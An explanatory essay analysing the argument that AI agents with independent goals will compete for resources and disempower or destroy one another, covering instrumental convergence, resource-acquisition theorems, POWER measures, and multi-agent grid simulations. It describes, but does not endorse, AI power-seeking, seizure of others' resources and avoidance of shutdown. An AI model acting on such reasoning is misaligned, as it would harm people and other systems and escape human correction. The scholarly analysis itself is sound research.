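# Why AI agents with independent final goals tend to compete for resources and disempower one another

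## What are independent final goals, and what is claimed about agents that have them?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the outside world, has beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have mostly asked how such an agent would treat humans, but much the same reasoning applies to how it would treat another AI. On one view, even two agents with no hostility toward each other will compete for resources if they want different things, and each will have a reason to weaken or destroy the other.

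Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, states this view in two sentences of *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) and treats it as obvious. He first posted the paper in May 2023, and Lawfare, which covers law and national security, published it a year later. His main argument is that an AI would have reason not to build a more capable successor, and he uses the claim about rival agents to support it. But that claim would apply to any two agents with different goals, whoever built them, so it is worth examining separately.

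### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because getting it helps with a final goal. An AI whose final goal is to make paper clips (the standard example in this field) will want wire, electricity and a working factory, and it will stop wanting any of them that no longer helps. "Want" can be a metaphor here because, as Salib points out, the arguments only require that a capable system pursuing an objective act as if it had mental states, whether or not it does.

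Researchers usually write final goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what an option will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the highest sum. Suppose utility is the number of paper clips made. A machine that makes 100 clips for certain has an expected utility of 100. A machine with an equal chance of making 300 clips or none has an expected utility of 150, so the agent chooses the second machine.

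This is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, and it fits any ranking of outcomes. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defends it with an example of an agent that violates it. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. He expects self-improving systems to get rid of such flaws. Tarsney also uses the assumption, but doubts the argument that optimization must produce agents of this kind.

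The idea that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted those tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

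Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Together they suggest that agents with different final goals would still all need matter and energy. Tarsney reports, however, that the philosopher Gallow accepts some convergent goals but doesn't count power among them, and that Thorstad finds the formal arguments for power-seeking inadequate. Tarsney himself sees at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, though he thinks it may be less predictive than its defenders hope.

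### Salib's definition and claim

Salib calls two agents independent when either can achieve its final goal without the other achieving its own. For example, an AI that makes paper clips and another that collects steel are independent if the clip maker can succeed while the steel collector fails, and vice versa. Two agents can be independent whether or not both can succeed together.

Most of the agents in these arguments are maximizers, which never finish achieving their goals. For them, the natural reading of "independent" is that one agent's utility can rise without the other's rising. Salib seems to intend this, since he contrasts independent goals with goals that vary in lockstep.

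He writes that independent agents are, "trivially", "competitors for resources and have an incentive to disempower or destroy one another". Disempowering an agent means reducing what it can bring about, and destroying it is the extreme case.

It is easy to confuse independence with other ways in which two goals can be related:

| Relation between the goals | Example with paper clips and steel |
| --- | --- |
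| Independent | One agent wants paper clips, the other wants steel bars in storage. Either can have a good year while the other has a bad one. |
| Uncorrelated | A lottery gives each agent a goal from the same long list, with a separate draw for each. Knowing that one agent drew paper clips gives no clue to what the other drew. |
| Opposed | One agent wants as many paper clips in the world as possible. The other wants steel never to become paper clips, and so wants as few as possible. |
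| Tied | Both agents want there to be many paper clips, and neither cares who makes them. |

Opposed goals satisfy Salib's definition because either agent can succeed while the other fails, and only if the other fails. The definition therefore covers both enemies and agents that may have nothing to fight over. His claim is close to trivial for enemies, but whether it holds for the clip maker and the steel collector depends on how much steel there is and what else they could do.

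"Uncorrelated" describes how a pair of goals came about. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulates two agents sharing a small grid and draws their goals separately. He calls these "independent terminal goals", but they are not always independent in Salib's sense, since separate draws can by chance give both agents the goal of a world full of paper clips. If a company gives all its AIs goals to do with steel, those goals are correlated but may still be independent in Salib's sense. A simulation with uncorrelated goals also measures an average over many pairs of goals, whereas Salib's claim is about every independent pair.

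Two agents' goals can be partly tied. A steel collector that also values paper clips a little benefits slightly when a paper clip maker succeeds. It will usually still count as independent, because two agents' utilities always rise and fall together only when their goals are completely tied.

### The same written goal can make rivals

Two agents with the same goal may not be allies if the goal refers to the agent that holds it. A self-referential goal, such as "the paper clips I make", counts only what the agent itself does. A world-state goal, such as "the paper clips that exist", counts an outcome whoever brings it about. If an engineer copies the first goal from one AI into another, the words stay the same but "I" now refers to the second AI, just as two candidates who share the ambition "that I win the election" want different outcomes.

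Suppose two AIs have access to 100 kilograms of steel. The older AI can make 500 clips per kilogram, and the newer one can make 1,000. If each AI's goal is to make as many clips as possible itself, the older AI does best by keeping all the steel and making 50,000 clips. Every kilogram one AI uses is a loss to the other. If both AIs instead aim to maximize the total number of clips, the older AI does best by handing over all the steel, because the newer one can make 100,000 clips from it. The AIs then have no reason to compete for the steel, even though their abilities and the amount of steel are the same as before.

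Salib makes the same distinction. He says two AIs are direct competitors if each gets credit only for its own output, but their goals vary together perfectly if both get credit for every paper clip in the universe. Bostrom's example of an AI that maximizes the number of paper clips in its future lightcone (the region of the universe it could ever affect) is of the second kind, so two such AIs in the same region would have no conflict between their final goals.

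Salib expects real AIs to have self-referential goals by default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does itself, and the goals it learns will tend to resemble the reward. Rewarding it whenever anyone anywhere made a paper clip would teach it very little. The point about rewards seems right, but the point about goals is shakier. If the AI is the only thing making paper clips during training, then "clips I make" and "clips that exist" earn the same reward at every step, so the reward provides no basis for learning one goal rather than the other. Which goal it learns would have to depend on something else about the training, or on how such systems generalize.

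### Competing, weakening, eliminating

Salib's claim runs together three things that need separate arguments.

Two agents compete for a resource when both have a use for it and there isn't enough for both. They can compete without doing anything to each other, as when two firms bid for the same shipment of steel. In his talk, Omohundro argues only for roughly this kind of competition. He says that AIs will want space, time, free energy and matter, and won't particularly care whom they hurt in getting them. An agent that is indifferent in this way does harm when the easiest way of getting steel involves harm, but has no reason to hurt anyone if it can get the steel more easily elsewhere.

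Reducing a rival's power means acting against the rival, for example by wrecking the steel collector's trucks or locking it out of the mine. This benefits the agent only if the rival's freedom to act would otherwise set back the agent's goals by more than the effort and the risk of retaliation would. Taking resources sometimes also weakens a rival. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's own website, gives two reasons for acquiring resources early: the agent can use them for longer, and it gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others from using them.

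Eliminating the rival goes further still, because it also destroys whatever the rival might have supplied. The closest these early papers come to arguing for it is Bostrom's conclusion that an agent would often have instrumental reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. But a competitor isn't always a threat. A steel collector competes with the clip maker for steel, but if it can't damage the clip maker and has steel to sell, the clip maker may gain more from trading with it than from eliminating it.

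Bostrom also reaches his strongest conclusions about resources for a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals. He warns that where other powerful agents might exist, strategic considerations matter in ways that nobody yet fully understands, and may significantly qualify his conclusions. Salib's claim is about two agents, so it at least partly concerns cases that Bostrom left open, though this is less true of the case Salib cares most about, where one agent is much more capable than the other.

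### What independence leaves out

Agents can have separately achievable goals without being rivals, even in the mildest of the three senses. Suppose one agent's final goal is to make 32 plastic paper clips, and it owns a small press and a bag of plastic. Another's is to keep one ton of steel free of rust, and it owns a shed and a drum of oil. Either agent could fail while the other succeeds, so their goals are independent by Salib's definition. Neither has any use for what the other has, so they can work side by side indefinitely.

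However, the number 32 comes from a footnote in which Bostrom argues that even a goal this modest could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. After making the paperclips, an expected-utility maximizer could keep using more resources to recheck that there were 32, because each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. Salib likewise imagines an AI that cleans one room and then uses up a large share of the world's resources rechecking for dust.

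Bostrom's argument holds only if acquiring more has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do. Each check adds less than the one before, while raiding the shed would take effort and might get the press smashed. Once taking more has a real downside, the agent with 32 clips stops at some point. An agent built to stop when it is confident enough would never consider raiding the shed.

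A defender of Salib could say that such agents aren't the ones he has in mind. That's fair. He takes the standard argument for AI risk as given, instrumental convergence included, and his examples are maximizers drawing on the same steel. But then those assumptions are doing the work, and independence alone is not. Spelled out, the claim needs at least four further conditions:

- There is a shared rivalrous resource, meaning that both agents can use the same stock and whatever one of them uses is lost to the other (steel and electricity qualify, a published algorithm doesn't).
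- Each agent has a use for more of the resource than it can have if the other takes all that it wants.
- At least one of them is able to take the resource from the other, or shut the other out, for less than the resource is worth to it.
- No trade, division or joint project on offer would leave that agent better off than force would.

The last condition has some support from formal and informal work. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a mathematical model of resources to argue that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by taking resources by force. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) similarly holds that the likelihood of an AI's aggression toward humanity depends on what it expects from conflict compared with cooperation.

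Two agents are competitors if they share a resource and each has a use for more of it. An agent has a reason to disempower its rival only if it can also do so without unacceptable losses and has no better bargain available. It has a reason to destroy the rival only if it would also be better off with the rival gone than with the rival weakened but still running.

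## Why would an agent take resources from another it has nothing against?

Omohundro argued that a paper clip maker has reason to take a steel collector's steel if it can use it, even if it bears the collector no ill will. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled this argument mathematically and proved three short theorems about when an agent will draw resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. They admit that the theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions explicit, and some of them matter a great deal when the part of the world the agent doesn't care about contains another agent.

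### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The universe in this model consists of n separate regions. At every time step the agent chooses one action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and the region's current state. The agent has a pool of resources that it can split among the regions or hold back. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes further actions available, so the pool can include manufacturing techniques as well as steel and energy.

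The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Here Uᵢ depends only on the final state of region i. The agent considers every plan its resources allow and carries out one with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same number for every state of the region. Suppose the clip maker is indifferent to the collector's yard. Then it acts in the yard only to help it make clips somewhere else.

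Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a single region a "cheap lunch" if every step returns at least the resources that went into it and at least one step yields something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. Their illustration of a cheap lunch is a set of solar panels, which take energy to build and later pay it back. (The formal definition is a little stricter than this, because each step has to return what went into it. Panels qualify only if a single time step is long enough to cover both the building and the payback.)

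A cheap lunch also has to be compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions, which means it uses only resources that the plan doesn't need there. If the clip maker's only truck is at the factory all day, every day, it can't also fetch steel from the yard.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 shows that if an agent is indifferent to region i and has an optimal plan compatible with a cheap lunch there, at least one optimal plan draws new resources from region i. If the compatible plan draws nothing from the region, the agent can add the cheap lunch to it. This changes nothing in the other regions, because the lunch returns whatever it borrows, and the agent doesn't care what happens in region i. Total utility stays the same, so the new plan is optimal too.

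This only shows that the agent might take the resources, since the plan that leaves them alone is just as good. Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the resources would be useful. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a better plan for those other regions, one that would work if a cheap lunch in region i supplied it. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

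U(b) > u,

then every optimal plan draws new resources from region i. For example, if the clip maker can make 10,000 clips with its own steel and 14,000 with steel from the yard, it will get something out of the yard.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about region i, up to a point. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region. If

U(b) > u + Δ,

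then every optimal plan still draws new resources from region i. Suppose the clip maker would give up at most 3,000 clips to have the yard in its best state instead of its worst. It takes the steel, because 14,000 is more than 13,000. If it would give up as many as 5,000, the condition fails and the theorem no longer settles the matter. The clip maker might leave the yard alone, or it might find a way of taking steel that does little damage to whatever it values there.

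Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may also care at least modestly about the people in them. Theorem 3 suggests that, to stop an agent from drawing on the region, such concern must be at least as large as the gain from taking.

These theorems don't establish whether the clip maker steals the steel, buys it or picks up scrap. An optimal plan "draws new resources" from a region even if it takes only a single unit. A purchase also counts, because a clip maker that sends electricity into the yard and gets steel back has taken out something it didn't put in. To conclude that the agent will seize resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that trade will no longer benefit the agent more than force once it is much more powerful than whoever lives in the region.

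### The Bit Universe

Their worked example is a toy world in which every region holds the same number of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The agent wants ones, and it weights each region by how much it values ones there.

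Suppose region H contains 1011 and region V contains 0000. The agent gives H a weight of 0 and V a weight of 1, and it starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn zeros in V, and burning two of them gives it enough energy to set the other two to 1. If it burns all four bits in H instead, it has enough energy to set all four zeros in V to 1.

| Bits the agent burns in H | Most ones it can get in V |
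| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

Burning a bit takes no energy, so each bit in H is a free lunch. With u = 2 and U(b) = 4, Theorem 2 applies. The agent can reach four ones only by burning all of H, so it burns every bit there. It finishes in five steps because it can spend one step's energy in V while burning the next bit in H. It would do the same whether H was empty or contained another agent that needed those bits.

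Now suppose H starts as 1111 and the agent gives it a weight of w. The agent's utility is 2 + 4w if it leaves H alone and 4 if it burns everything there. So it burns everything in H if w is less than one half. If w is more than one half, it leaves H untouched and burns two of its own zeros in V, so moderate concern can protect a region entirely.

However, this only worked because H already looked the way the agent wanted. Suppose H starts as 1100, the agent gives it a weight of 0.6, and another agent lives there and wants that pattern kept. The first agent now does best by burning both zeros in H and one zero in V, then setting the remaining three zeros in V to ones. This gives it a utility of 4.2, compared with 3.2 if it leaves H alone. The first agent does care about H, but it wants ones there, so the resident loses half of its pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about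 humans, whose preferences are unlikely to match the state such an agent would push their region into.

### A neighbor that can't hit back

Only one agent in this model optimizes anything. Any other agent is part of its region, and its behavior is part of the fixed rule for how that region responds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can handle other agents only by assuming that the optimizer has some general way of predicting the effects of its actions in those agents' regions.

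The model leaves almost no room for retaliation, and in practice fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons for leaving a neighbor alone. The state of V depends only on what the optimizer does in V, so a steel collector in H can't damage a factory in V. It also can't touch the resources that the optimizer has held back. The worst it can do is keep whatever the optimizer sends into H.

The optimizer also has unlimited foresight. It compares every feasible plan and knows how each would turn out, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to omniscience. They can't say when a more limited system would discover that it would benefit from stripping a region, although they think a sufficiently powerful one very likely would strip it if it could work out how. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that even a system that runs on a collection of learned habits,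 with no single utility function, could respond to the usefulness of power. They expect very capable systems to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems, and a system that plans should notice what it could do with resources. I find it plausible that such a system would notice this, but that doesn't guarantee it will follow the optimal plan.

Two further simplifications favor taking resources. One is that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, whereas a real fire in the yard could spread to the factory. The other is that extra resources never harm the agent, since it can always leave them unused. Gallow questions this second assumption in *Instrumental Divergence*, arguing that it isn't irrational to prefer having less, because more options take more deliberation and having more than others can cause resentment and competition.

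### What if there is plenty elsewhere?

The physicist Frank Tipler claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. By the same argument, a steel collector would be safe, since an AI that can mine asteroids has little need for the steel in one yard.

An agent can take nearby resources as well as distant ones, even if, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant, there may be far more energy elsewhere and solar panels may work better in the asteroid belt. Suppose a distant depot offers 1,000 tons of steel and the yard holds another 10, which take the equivalent of 2 tons to fetch. The agent ends up with 1,008 tons if it takes everything and 1,000 if it spares the yard. It gains from taking the nearby resources whenever they are worth more than the resources used to collect them, however much there is elsewhere. For Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite figures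 of roughly 10 million joules of sunlight per square meter of land per day, plus about 100 million joules stored in the plants and other biomass on an average square meter. They find it hard to believe that collecting this energy would use up more than it is worth.

This is a good reply if the agent is in no hurry. In the paper's model, only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop, so even if its one truck is busy at the depot, it can come for the yard's steel later. Outside the model, delay matters. If the truck can bring back 100 tons a day from the depot, the agent gives up 90 tons by spending a day fetching 10 from the yard, so it should leave the yard alone for as long as the depot lasts. A large supply elsewhere can therefore delay the collector's loss, possibly for a long time. It also makes the last 10 tons less valuable to any agent whose need for steel falls as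 its stock grows.

### How much more does the agent want?

Suppose two agents each hold 50 units of a resource, and one can try to seize the other's share. If it tries, it has a 60% chance of ending up with all 100 units and a 40% chance of ending up with 1.

Suppose an agent holds 50 units of resources and can try to take another agent's, with a 60% chance of ending up with 100 units and a 40% chance of ending up with 1. If its utility equals the number of units it holds, trying has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4, compared with 50 for doing nothing, so it tries. Now suppose its utility is the natural logarithm of the number of units, so that every doubling adds the same amount of utility. Doing nothing has a utility of ln 50, or about 3.91, and trying has an expected utility of 0.6 × ln 100 + 0.4 × ln 1, or about 2.76. That is equivalent to holding about 16 units for certain,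 so this agent keeps its 50. It would need about an 85% chance of success before it tried, whereas the agent with linear utility needs only about 49.5%.

The logarithmic agent would still take an extra unit of resources if it could do so without losing or risking anything, and Theorem 2 applies to it just as it does to the linear agent. Diminishing returns make the agent less willing to gamble what it already has, so they give a neighbor a lot of protection if it can fight back but very little otherwise.

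*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists risk aversion and bounded utility among the ways to make an agent less willing to strip one region to benefit another. The simplest bounded goal has a cap. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has at least 50 units at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. If it already has 50 units and they are perfectly safe, it won't attack, because attacking would lower its chance of having enough from 100% to 60%.

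But stocks can burn and machines can break. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent loses its 50 units. A second stock of 50, with a separate 5% chance of loss, would cut the chance of losing everything from 5% to 0.25%. The agent therefore has a reason to take its neighbor's 50 units as a spare, as long as the attempt adds less than 4.75 percentage points to its chance of failure. A third stock would reduce the risk by only about another 0.24 points, so a much smaller danger would be enough to deter the agent. As with Bostrom's 32 paper clips, the reason to take more shrinks but never quite disappears. However, the agent might do just as well by arranging to borrow from its neighbor in an emergency.

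An agent could be limited in how it chooses instead of in what it wants. Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent might "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. If a 95% chance of success is good enough, the agent with one stock is already satisfied. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing is clearly safe, because building a powerful maximizer to do the job would also be good enough. A satisficer has no particular reason to choose that plan, but its rule allows it.

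How much this helps depends on what goals real systems have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. They think developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, for which extreme amounts of resources would be useful. Still, plenty of useful work has an obvious end point, and an AI whose only goal was to file one tax return by Friday would have little use for another agent's resources.

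### Being useful and being worth pursuing

Becoming a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet most people sensibly don't try. Gallow uses this example to distinguish the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it, which also depends on the drawbacks, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery. Gallow rejects the reply that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. A drawback, Gallow argues, is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

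Gallow then asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were drawn at random. It would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its current desires, and toward choices that leave it more options later. Gallow finds no bias toward acquiring resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that most of the analysis concerns one-off decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve sequences of decisions, where an agent can gather means early and use them later. They add that what Gallow says about sequences is consistent with instrumental convergence.

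Gallow's argument conflicts with the three theorems less than it seems to. Gallow asks what an agent with unknown desires will probably do, while Theorem 2 assumes an agent that already has a use for what its neighbor holds. Salib's two AIs fit that assumption because both need the same steel, so his claim about them can be true even if a randomly chosen agent has no general tendency to gather resources.

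Thorstad takes a similar distinction further. Power could help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and many agents could pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without worrying about them. He also points out that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a large one. The agent would then prefer to move resources into that region.

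That reply is more convincing about humans than about rival AIs. Designers have an obvious reason to make a clip maker care about people, and much less reason to make it care whether another company's AI gets its steel, though a general aversion to theft and sabotage would protect both people and rival AIs. Salib's claim also requires much less than the conclusion Thorstad attacks. An AI could lock a competitor out of a mine without coming close to disempowering humanity, so evidence that few agents would go that far doesn't show that few would lock out a competitor.

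Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the objection that designers will sometimes try to instill such values and fail. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system ends up pursuing something that was only correlated with reward during training. But Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems get more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then say whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

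This shows that a fairly ordinary language model can recognize that an instruction has unstated limits. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do partway through a long task, when it can take what it needs from another system and nobody has asked it a moral question.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges an earlier step in the argument. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited resources as resting on two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin accepts the first but argues that the leading philosophical accounts of promoting a goal don't support the second. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarize his case, promoting a goal means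 making success more likely than some alternative would, and extreme accumulation generally doesn't make success more likely than moderate accumulation does.

They answer that extreme accumulation would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate accumulation. They also argue that a capable agent could seek power alongside whatever works best for its goal, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may matter most for survival. The dispute over extreme amounts matters less between two AIs, because a moderate need is enough to bring the clip maker to the collector's yard if it holds the only steel within reach. However, a moderate need is also easier to meet by buying some of the steel.

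### When does convergence predict anything?

Tarsney gives a partial answer by treating power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Taking resources from a harmless neighbor without losing anything is roughly like this, because the taker keeps its old options and gains new ones.

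Most choices open some options and close others, and then there may be no general fact about which position is more powerful. One of Tarsney's proofs shows why. With four possible outcomes, suppose an agent must choose between two abilities:

- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3.
- It can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

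An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should choose the ability to rule one out, which guarantees a good result, over the ability to raise one outcome's probability, which gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which ability a random agent would probably choose. Similarly, attacking a neighbor might gain an agent more steel but lose it a trading partner, and some agents would rather have the partner.

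Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most expected-utility maximizers would want such power unless pursuing it had very serious downsides or their prospects were already very good. Convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives. It is therefore more useful for predicting how an AI would treat another it could overwhelm than how it would treat an equal.

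An agent that seeks power may still have no reason to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other suggestion. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting its outcome only if the others can't prevent it, so Tarsney thinks power must then be at least partly rivalrous. The clip maker and the steel collector are in that position if they both want the last ton of steel. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out exactly when disempowering other agents becomes a convergent goal. Harris's simulations of two agents on a shared grid are one attempt to measure how often their interests in power conflict.

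## Does one agent's gain in power come at the other's expense?

Two agents can conflict over power even in a world with only four possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a grid of two rows and two columns. Agent H picks the row, then agent A sees the row and picks the column. Each outcome gives each agent a reward between 0 and 1. All eight rewards are independent random draws, so the agents' goals are uncorrelated.

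A's expected reward is 2/3, because whichever row H picks, A takes the better of two random numbers. H doesn't know what A wants, so the best it can do is pick the row with the higher average reward for itself. That gives H a lower expected reward of 37/60, or about 0.62.

| Arrangement | H expects | A expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H picks the row, then A picks the column | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| A is stuck in one column, and H knows which | 0.67 | 0.50 |
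| H picks both the row and the column | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| H and A have the same goal, and both know it | 0.80 | 0.80 |

H gains 0.18 by taking over A's choice, and A loses 0.17, even though H has nothing against A. If they shared a goal, H would gain nothing by taking over, because A would already make the choice H wanted.

H gains slightly even if A is held to one column that H doesn't choose, but only because H can't otherwise predict A. If H knew A's rewards, it could work out which column A would pick in each row, and it would expect 0.67 while leaving A free to choose. Taking over A's choice would still be better for H, at 0.80. Both agents could also do better than they do by default, without a takeover, if they knew all eight rewards and agreed on the outcome with the highest total. Each could then expect about 0.71.

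The agents conflict here because the setup allows only one outcome, which both must accept. A clip maker and a steel collector with plenty of steel for both aren't in that position.

### Measuring one agent's power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take many possible reward functions, work out how well an agent could do on each one from a given state, and average the results. They write the measure in capitals:

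POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

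Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the second state but has to come back each time, POWER falls to about 0.58 for a very far-sighted agent, because it can spend at most half its time in the second state.

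Turner and colleagues argue mainly from symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to those states, and going right is best in four. The same reasoning implies that most agents that maximize their average reward will avoid shutdown, if shutdown is a single state they can't leave and they could otherwise end up in several others.

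The paper acknowledges that this counts every assignment of rewards equally, while designers try to choose good ones. It also gives an example of an environment where gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems concern a single agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them, but they say nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

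### Two agents and several equilibria

With two agents, the best either can do from a state depends on what the other will do. A natural way to handle this is to assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy while the other keeps the same one. But a game can have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose the clip maker's truck and the steel collector's truck meet at a narrow gate. If one goes first while the other waits, the first gets 10 and the other gets 4. If both enter, they jam and get nothing, and if both wait, they get 3 each. It is an equilibrium for either truck to go first while the other waits. So the clip maker's power at the gate is either 10 or 4, and this description doesn't determine which.

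Jacob Stavrianos, in a project mentored by Alex Turner, defines a player's POWER as the best reward it could get against the other players' actual strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. In constant-sum games, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos proves that their POWERs then add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form an equilibrium.

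The proof is that the best payoff each player could get is at least as large as the payoff it actually gets, and the actual payoffs always add up to c. The best payoffs therefore add up to at least c, and they add up to exactly c only if every player is already doing the best it can.

Suppose a chess win is worth 1 and a loss 0, with draws counted as wins for Black. Two beginners may each make mistakes that a perfect reply would punish, so each has the power to win and their POWERs add up to 2. If both play perfectly, one has a POWER of 1 and the other has 0. Total POWER is therefore fixed only between players who make no mistakes. Between such players, any change to the game that gives one more POWER must take the same amount from the other, as long as the total reward stays fixed.

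The players in a two-player constant-sum game have opposed goals, and Salib's claim was already close to trivial in that case. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports only a partial result for the opposite extreme, where all players get the same payoff. It also hypothesizes a general link between how closely players' goals align and how scarce power is.

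The four-outcome world lies between the extremes. The two agents' expected rewards add up to 1.28 when A picks the column and 1.30 when H picks everything, so taking over mostly moves reward from one agent to the other, even though their goals aren't opposed. But the total isn't fixed, since it reaches 1.42 if they agree on an outcome.

### Train one agent, freeze it, then train the other

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by fixing the order in which the agents learn. They think of H as a human and A as a powerful AI. Such an AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human would seem to be standing still. Their agents move around a grid, and the procedure is as follows:

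1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Train H to do as well as it can on its own reward function while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and train A to do as well as it can against it.
4. Calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every state with both policies running, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

H's POWER in a state s is then

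POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

where V_H is what H's frozen policy earns from s onward against the trained A. (The main text subtracts A's reward instead of H's, which is a misprint.) A's POWER has the same form, with A's reward and A's policy. Unlike the single-agent version, H's POWER doesn't assume that H plays optimally, since H learned to deal with an A that wandered at random.

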